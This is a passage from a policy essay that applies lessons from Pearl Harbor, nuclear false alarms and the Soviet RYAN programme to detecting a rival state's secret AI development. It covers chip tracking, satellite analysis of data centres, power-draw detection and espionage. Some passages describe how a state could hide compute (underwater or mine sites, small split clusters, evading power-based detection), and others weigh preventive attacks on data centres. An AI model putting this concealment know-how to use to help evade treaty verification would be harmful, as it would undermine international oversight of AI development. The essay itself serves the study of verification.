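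Israel was also watching for the wrong thing. Egyptian doctrine called for starting a war by bombing Israel's air force, so the head of Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had judged Israel's air defences too strong and planned to send ground forces across the canal first. The airfields were therefore a poor indicator of the new plan, even if they might have been a reliable indicator of the old one. Israel had assumed it would get 48 hours of unambiguous warning, and it ordered a partial call-up of reserves only on the morning of the attack.

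### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The terms "signal" and "noise" entered the study of surprise attacks largely through Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She wanted to understand how Japan could surprise the United States in December 1941 when American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. She concluded that the signals, or clues that pointed to the attack, had reached people along with a great deal of noise, or clues that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Once the attack had happened, it was easy to tell them apart.

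The clues were also scattered. Copple recounts that the Navy sent a war warning on 27 November and learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, but kept both from the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii to protect its sources. Two independent indicators can raise a probability from 16% to 62% only if the same person has both. On the morning of the attack, Army radar operators saw aircraft approaching, and the lieutenant on duty told them to ignore the planes because he took them for American bombers. That was a reasonable guess given the base rate, but he didn't check it by radio, as he could have.

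Blum and Paté-Cornell rebuilt the Navy's problem as a Bayesian calculation, starting from 26 November, when American listeners last picked up radio signals that they attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers. Naval intelligence took the silence that followed as evidence that the carriers were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of hearing nothing at 80% if the carriers were at home, but also at 80% if they were far out in the open Pacific. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so the silence could not help the Navy tell a fleet at home from one on its way to Hawaii. It did count against some other places, such as the waters off China, where they put the chance of silence at 20%.

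Even a perfect reasoner would not have been confident of an attack on Hawaii. In the reconstruction, the Philippines remained by far the more likely target, and on 6 December the probability of an attack within the next seven days on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, was only 2.5%. Yet according to the calculation, Oahu should have been put on alert on 2 December, when the probability was even lower. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a successful surprise attack there would be 100,000 times as bad as the alert, so a tiny probability was enough to justify the alert.

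They admit that hardly any evidence shows American commanders weighed the consequences this way, and they chose the figures knowing what had happened. Still, the general point holds even if the ratio is far off. Putting a fleet to sea disrupts its training and does little other harm, so it makes sense even when the chance of an attack is slim. Attacking another country's data centres would do far more harm, so the Pearl Harbor calculation doesn't support ordering such an attack at a probability of 2.5%.

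### Why warnings fail after they arrive

Richard Betts, a political scientist, thinks warning usually fails at a later stage than Wohlstetter's account suggests. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he blames the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He makes the same argument in *Surprise Attack* about Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, finding that political leaders did not believe the warnings they had.

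A leader who waits after a good warning may be reasoning soundly, either from a very low base rate or from a belief that a false alarm would do great harm. Only a leader who refuses to update at all is reasoning badly, but the three cases look alike from outside. Israel's leaders in 1973 seem to have come close to refusing to update. Copple describes an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Analysts interpreted everything Egypt did on the assumption that the checklist was right.

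Errors also harm leaders personally, and this harm may differ from the harm to their country. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* observes that policymakers who act on a warning publicly lose political capital and get a reputation for raising false alarms if the threat doesn't materialize. This raises their threshold for action above what would be best for the country.

Betts considers the obvious remedies (worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, reorganised agencies and rewards for analysts) and finds them either impractical for busy leaders or likely to create new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, amounts to lowering the cut-off for a warning, which produces more false alarms, and leaders stop listening after enough of them.

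A government also cannot always tell which of its warnings were false. If it mobilises in response to a warning, the enemy may notice and call off the attack, which makes the warning look like a mistake. Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973 over an expected Egyptian attack that never came, and the next warning was harder to believe. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings into simple successes and failures, and cases like this are a good reason not to. They also distort the statistics, because warnings that prevented an attack are recorded as false alarms. Similarly, a state that wrecked a rival's AI data centre might never learn whether a recursion had been about to start there.

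Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed part of the problem on people's inability to rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, "which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). At one planning session, American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant and ended further apart than they began. Copple concludes that military planners should work from ambiguous evidence instead of waiting for an unambiguous warning. This approach suits defensive measures, such as dispersing ships or calling up reserves, but not a preventive attack.

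## What nuclear early warning has shown

A missile launch is close to an ideal subject for a warning system. The Soviet Union and the United States each knew what the other's missiles looked like in flight from watching many tests, and they spent decades building satellites and radars to detect them. They still had frequent false alarms.

After a series of embarrassing false alarms, two American senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American command posts held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America, or roughly two a week. Another 3,703 conferences dealt with routine matters, such as harmless detections or changes to the sensors. Only four alarms led to the next stage, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers. Nobody had ever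 convened the last stage, which would have included the president.

Some things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat like a rocket engine's. The Air Force kept its satellites sensitive anyway so that they wouldn't miss a launch, and relied on officers to reject the false alarms. In signal detection theory, this amounts to setting a very lenient threshold for the machines and a much stricter one for the officers.

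### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack had somehow moved from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers cleared the alarm within minutes by checking the raw satellite data and calling the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack. The officers had doubted the warning from the start, partly because relations with Moscow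 were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. At 2:26 a.m. the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines.

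Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors themselves showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and they differed between command posts. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Engineers then installed a program to recognise the error if it came back. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Secretary of Defense told President Carter that the error came back three days later and that the program did not immediately catch it.

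During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, by telephone to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. Kimball's date seems more likely, because the June alarm happened at night and the number 2,200 contains only 2s and zeros.

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system showed one American missile launch, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he hadn't been certain. The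 satellite's sensors had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, which scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. To them, the rocket resembled an American missile fired from a submarine, perhaps to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but specialists still disagree about how serious the alarm was.

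### Why nobody launched

The American system used satellites to detect heat and radars to detect solid objects, a good pairing because few harmless things can trigger both. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts that in October 1960, a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles after picking up the rising Moon. The Moon reflects radar waves but has no rocket plume, while a sunlit cloud can resemble a plume but doesn't produce a missile's radar track. The two sensors are therefore nearly independent, so under Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack rises quickly when both report one.

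Early-warning sensors are independent only until their data pass through the same computer. A fault at NORAD could put a complete false attack on everyone's screens, and officers in 1979 and 1980 discovered the mistake because they could still check the sensors separately. A second sensor was less useful in 1995, because the Norwegian rocket was real and any working sensor would have detected it. The radar crews had to keep tracking the rocket to find out where it was going.

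That took time, and there was little of it, especially if the missile might have come from a nearby submarine. In October 1979, Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got a call at four in the morning about a missile supposedly launched off Oregon. It turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

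Petrov's belief that a small attack made no sense also helped, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. The simulated attack of 1979 was as large as planners would expect a real one to be, so the same reasoning would have made that false alarm more convincing. In 1995, Russian officers had reason to fear even a single missile, because it could have been meant to blind them.

Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, concluded that more false alerts would occur but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because the same errors could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The statistics support Sagan's caution. If each of the 147 possible threats had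 carried a 2% chance of disaster, all of them would still have ended safely about one time in twenty. The four that reached a threat assessment conference are even weaker evidence of safety, since all four would have ended safely one time in sixteen even if each had carried a 50% chance of disaster.

The officers had recognised the bad data quickly, but there was some confusion afterwards while they searched for its source. Hart and Goldwater also wondered how the officers would have coped if a real attack had followed. An enemy who could insert obvious errors into a warning system might persuade its operators to ignore the next warning.

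False alarms can frighten the other side too. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and a senior State Department adviser thought the reply's language gratuitously insulting. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed American official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

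### RYAN and the search for intentions

The Soviet Union also wanted to know whether the United States was planning to launch missiles. This is closer to the problem of watching a rival's AI programme, because a plan, unlike a launch, produces no heat plume that sensors can detect. In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence then began an enormous search for signs of such a plan. The search was known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

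The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review of what American intelligence had known. The KGB told its officers abroad to watch the vice-president's crisis staff, the airfields used by the president's flying headquarters, and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. In London they watched banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and reported on blood drives. RYAN reportedly also tracked how late the lights stayed on in Western defence ministries and whether anyone had moved the original Declaration of Independence.

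A government preparing for nuclear war might well collect blood, hide its treasures and keep officials working late. But hospitals need blood in peacetime too, and officials work late for many reasons. Nobody had seen a country prepare for a surprise nuclear attack, so the KGB could not say how much more often these signs would appear before one. The signs' likelihood ratios may have been barely above 1.

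The way the KGB collected the reports made them even less useful. From February 1983, its stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Officers in London who worked on RYAN didn't believe a surprise attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow wanted. They passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised it as especially interesting. In March 1984 they took an item about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports usually didn't name their sources, so a reader in Moscow could have mistaken the newspaper story for secret intelligence.

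The Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. More data would not have helped, because the officers weren't reporting independently of their leaders' fears. A government that orders its spies to look for a rival's secret superintelligence project, and rewards those who find signs of one, should expect the same cycle.

RYAN also had a computer model, which the KGB started using in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data into a single score for Soviet strength, on a scale where the United States always scored 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a preemptive attack might be justified, though the Board found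 no evidence that anyone had connected the score to military plans.

The score looked scientific, which may have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. But its designers reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War, and nobody could test whether those factors predicted a nuclear attack. The score also contained very little information about American plans, and it could fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if nobody in Washington had considered war. To infer an American attack from Soviet weakness, the KGB had to assume that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead.

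A cabinet that treats a rival's lead in AI as a sign of attack makes the same assumption.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO held the exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence routinely watched it. This time the participants also simulated the move from normal readiness to a general alert, and some American aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners had long expected an attack to begin under cover of an exercise, and they planned to begin their own the same way. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill.

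The Soviet response was unusual. Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an imminent nuclear attack. Soviet air units stopped nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. These steps would have made sense both for a force about to strike first and for one that wanted to survive an attack without provoking it. The Soviet Union would have wanted to keep them secret in either case.

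American officers noticed only part of this at the time, and they did nothing. The Board thought the officers were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. An American alert in response would have given Soviet officers much stronger evidence that an attack was coming.

The Board thought American intelligence agencies had made the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In two assessments in 1984, the agencies said they "strongly" believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board complained that they had explained away contrary evidence to reach a single firm conclusion. It wanted them to set out each plausible reading (propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear) with its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting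 it. Even if real fear was the least likely of the three, it might have deserved the most attention because wrongly rejecting it could have been the most dangerous mistake.

The Board concluded that the fear had been real and that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the report released, took this as proof of a real war scare. After more documents were released, Kaplan (2021) argued in *Apocalypse Averted* that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians knew. The documents included intelligence that a Soviet air commander had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

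In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses archives from former Soviet allies to argue that most of this is a myth. He argues that RYAN was still little more than a research project in 1983 and that Soviet leaders never considered a preemptive strike. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Several senior Soviet officials later denied knowing of any plans to preempt a NATO attack, and the available records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, don't mention Able Archer.

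Miles has the stronger case about the leadership. Soviet leaders who thought nuclear war might be imminent would probably have left some trace of their fear. But some Soviet records are still secret, and the aircraft in East Germany and Poland would have been just as ready even if the leaders were calm. The danger may have been that an officer there would misread an accident or an American alert, and minutes of Moscow meetings would not show that risk.

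Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leadership feared an attack during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, despite having had four decades, defectors, interviews and the archives of several dissolved states to draw on. An intelligence service has far less time and evidence during a crisis, so it seems unlikely to get an unambiguous signal of a rival's intentions before it has to act.

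### Putting machine learning into the system

Machine learning could improve parts of missile warning. A program can compare a heat source with thousands of earlier ones within seconds. If it sorts harmless detections from launches more quickly, leaders might get an extra minute to think.

Teaching a program what an attack looks like is much harder, because machine-learning systems learn from examples and nobody has any of a large nuclear missile attack. Developers can use missile tests, which are real but not attacks, and simulations, which show what their designers think an attack would look like. A system trained on simulations might have classified the false alarm of November 1979 as an attack with extremely high confidence, because NORAD's screens were showing a simulated attack. With no real attacks to test the system on, its developers also could not measure how often it would miss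 one.

Because attacks are so rare, even a program with a very low error rate could raise more false alarms than real ones. The American command posts held 3,850 conferences of all kinds in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied. If a program had mistaken one in a thousand of those events for an attack, it would have raised about four false alarms in a period when no attack occurred.

Human operators are supposed to catch these errors, but people tend to trust a machine that is nearly always right. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British plane as an enemy missile, and the crew had very little time to question that classification. Petrov doubted his satellites partly because they were new and he knew their weaknesses. An officer who has watched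 an AI system judge correctly for ten years would have less reason to doubt it, and probably less practice working without it.

AI could also hide the kind of clues that revealed earlier errors. In June 1980 the numbers kept changing and the command posts' screens did not match, so the officers could see that something was broken. An AI system that combined every source into a single assessment with a probability might remove such contradictions before anyone saw them. Warning centres that use AI should therefore let officers check each sensor's data separately, as officers did in 1979 and 1980.

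The time available for decisions may also shrink, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear will happen with fast autonomous weapons. If one side can decide faster, the other may feel that it has to decide faster too.

The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch. Perimeter, the "dead hand" system it developed in the 1980s, could pass launch orders to missiles if contact with the leadership had been lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, according to the National Security Archive. A few officers in a bunker still had to act. Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory would have been a far clearer signal than any radar warning, but would have come too late to prevent the attack.

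The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in 2024, and Xi's reported understanding with Donald Trump in November 2026 was similar. The American commitment of 2022 also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision. This matters because a promise about the launch order alone would not cover the warning system. A president could have six minutes to make the final decision in person and know only what an AI system had concluded about the attack.

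A government could also use AI to revive something like RYAN. A language model could read every newspaper in a rival country and track far more than RYAN's 40,000 indicators, without a staff of 200 to enter the data. It would still have no past cases of the danger to learn from, and its warnings would reflect the biases of the officials who chose what it looked for.

### When a warning runs out

Waiting is certain to show whether a missile alarm is real. If Petrov had waited, the missiles would have appeared on radar or failed to appear, and within about half an hour everyone would have known whether there had been an attack. But waiting could have been catastrophic if the alarm had been real.

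An alarm about a rival's intentions can last for years, because the absence of an attack doesn't rule out that the rival is still preparing one. In September 1984, ten months after Able Archer had ended without an attack, the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, still wrote that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

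A warning about AI progress could last just as long. Missile engineers know that a rocket has to burn fuel and follow a predictable path, so they know what to look for and when to stop looking. No comparable signs or timing are known for an intelligence recursion. If a cabinet hears that a rival will start one by March and sees no sign of it by the end of the month, the project may have failed or never existed, but it may also be late or already running in a building that looks unchanged.

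## What a rival can and cannot see of AI development

A rival can learn quite a lot about an AI data centre from outside, but very little about the work inside it. An intelligence recursion would need chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which leave traces, but an ordinary AI company needs them too. The table roughly grades the main indicators by the four tests for a clear signal, assuming there is no inspection agreement.

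| Indicator | Appears only with the danger | Comes in time | Others can check it | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Data-centre construction | No | Yes, by a year or more | Yes | Usually |
| Power use | No, though it can reveal training | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Published benchmarks | No | Months late | Yes, if the model is public | Yes |
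| Model releases | No | Months late | Yes | Yes |
| Movements of researchers | No | Perhaps | Partly | Rarely |
| Sudden secrecy | No | Perhaps | Partly | Rarely |
| Espionage inside a laboratory | Nearly, if the source is good | Perhaps | No | No |

### Counting chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient to count because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They also cite Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million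 unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster.

Even governments that cooperated closely would miss some chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could find 98.5% of the 20.2 million existing chips if they agreed to work together. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips.

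American officials learn much less about China from Nvidia's sales than they used to. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's statement that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and analysts expect its share of Chinese AI chips to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. Outsiders therefore estimate Chinese production from the bottlenecks that constrain it. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia, even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home. A change in export policy could quickly make these limits obsolete. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling three million American H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

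Purchasing records reveal some details of a rival's AI development. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses the Chinese military's procurement documents, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a Chinese university's contract for a facial-recognition server. A secret superintelligence project would presumably not publish its procurement requests, but Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

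Chip counts are more useful for ruling out a recursion than for confirming one. Companies buy chips by the hundred thousand to serve customers, so a large order is weak evidence of a recursion. A rival that clearly has few chips is probably not running a large recursion, provided that one needs a lot of hardware.

### Data centres from above

An AI data centre is hard to mistake for a warehouse because it has rows of backup generators, a nearby electrical substation, and cooling equipment that usually stands on the roof or around the walls because the building produces so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use these features. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite pictures for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

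Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's power capacity by counting the cooling units, measuring the fans and comparing them with commercial products. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

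Finding the sites is harder. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Intelligence agencies presumably find more, but outsiders don't know how much more.

Outsiders can also estimate the size of some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

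Experts still make mistakes and disagree. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expects an Amazon campus in Indiana to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

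Satellite pictures are most useful for checking what companies announce. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. At Colossus, the Memphis site where Elon Musk's company xAI runs 200,000 chips, an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines when the company had sought permits for 15.

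Large AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. But FAS found that pictures of a finished site show little except whether there are cars in the car park.

The hardest thing for a rival to see is what a site is used for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's capacity as 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists Google DeepMind as its user, but marks the user as "speculative". If analysts can't tell who uses a data centre in Nebraska, they are unlikely to learn from a photograph what one in Inner Mongolia is computing.

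Electricity use reveals more if someone can measure it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes how to recognise AI training from a data centre's power draw. The strongest evasion method in the paper escaped detection in only about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well. But a hostile government controls its own grid and does not have to share the readings. Every AI company also trains models, so detecting training would not prove that a recursion was under way.

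### How well a secret site could hide

These methods work best on large sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A program they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A data centre of about 1 megawatt can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits in a 12-metre container.

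Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and split a training run among them. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. They would therefore track chips instead of buildings. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would use infrared pictures and social media posts to find suspicious buildings, but someone would then have to go inside to inspect them.

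A state could also try to hide a data centre under water or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, at a cost that makes sense only if its main aim is concealment. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find, although maintenance might reveal it. The builders of a data centre in a mine could pass off the digging as mining, but the finished site may be easier to detect.

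An underwater data centre would be better evidence of danger than an ordinary one, since few innocent companies would pay so much to hide one. Even then, the owner might be hiding it from saboteurs.

It is harder to estimate how long a site could stay secret than how big it could be. The risk of discovery is probably highest during construction, and a state can avoid most of that risk by moving chips into an existing building. Suppose that intelligence agencies had a 25% chance per year of finding a finished site. The site would have an 87% chance of staying secret for six months and a 42% chance of staying secret for three years. Even with a 50% chance of discovery per year, it would stay secret for six months about 71% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show that a project that needs only a few months of secrecy has good odds against fairly capable agencies.

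The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing China could divert if it began a competent effort one year before an agreement with the United States. China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without the United States "getting unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. American officials might well suspect something but, like the cabinet with the three ambiguous pieces of evidence, they could not be sure.

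### Benchmarks, silence and spies

If a company releases a model, anyone can test it, and everyone knows that everyone can. Model releases and benchmark scores therefore create common knowledge better than any other indicator. But the company chooses what to release and when, so a score shows only the minimum the company could do some months ago. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are around eight months behind the leading ones, though this compares only the models that developers have chosen to show.

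A rival can also learn from what is not published. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, and his reasoning was sound because physicists normally published such work. IFP finds that AI companies now disclose very little, whereas in 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. If nine in ten harmless laboratories already keep their best methods secret, secrecy has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. It would be stronger evidence if a laboratory that used to publish suddenly stopped, but many have stopped for commercial reasons.

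Researchers' movements are also hard to interpret. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests watching job advertisements, along with building permits and water use. Advertisements may show that a company is growing, but famous researchers who drop out of sight may only have joined a secretive start-up.

A rival can observe the research directly only if it has a spy in the laboratory or access to its computers. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who advise the US government on AI security, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports their warning that attackers could steal or watch models in today's top data centres, and probably in those under construction.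 Lawfare describes another vulnerability, created when several companies rent space in the same data centre and share its network connections, as they often do.

The Harrises want tighter security, so they have a reason to stress the threat. If they are even half right, Chinese leaders may know more about American AI progress than American leaders know about China's. The Washington Times (2025) reported that American policymakers were slowly admitting how little they knew about private laboratories anywhere. IFP wants the American intelligence agencies to create a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology that could warn when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk.

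Stolen information can also be false. IFP recommends that American agencies and AI companies mislead foreign spies as well as track them. If they do, a Chinese officer who obtains a laboratory's research plan will have to wonder whether somebody planted it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. A well-placed human source is probably the best single indicator on the list, but a government can't safely reveal it to anyone else.

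### DeepSeek and progress that needs no new building

After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw other evidence. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters to detect the first superintelligence. The essay cites DeepSeek as a recent example of how hard it is to judge a rival's progress.

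American export rules had kept the best chips out of China, and many observers who judged progress by hardware expected Chinese models to stay well behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out only months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million in chip time, excluding earlier research and experiments.

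DeepSeek had hidden very little of this. It published V3 and a detailed technical report in December 2024, a month before the panic. Better methods had let it do more with each chip, which nobody could have learned by counting its chips.

Even afterwards, it was plausible either that DeepSeek had found much more efficient methods or that it had more chips than it admitted. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the export rules barred it from buying. Under either explanation, chip counts were a poor guide to DeepSeek's progress, because they either missed its gains in efficiency or left out some of its chips.

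Outsiders can still be unsure which chips a developer used to train a model. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, and Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, had to use company disclosures, supply-chain data and engineering estimates to investigate whether DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei chips.

Hardware still matters. R1 caught up with a model that already existed, and Chinese models are still behind American ones by most public measures. People who watched hardware correctly identified who was ahead but misjudged the size of the lead, and an error of that size is serious in a race that may be decided by a few months.

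Gains in efficiency also allow secret sites to be smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, in about five years a 10-megawatt building could do the work of a 100-megawatt building today. That would shrink a large site to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. Better algorithms would make this happen sooner.

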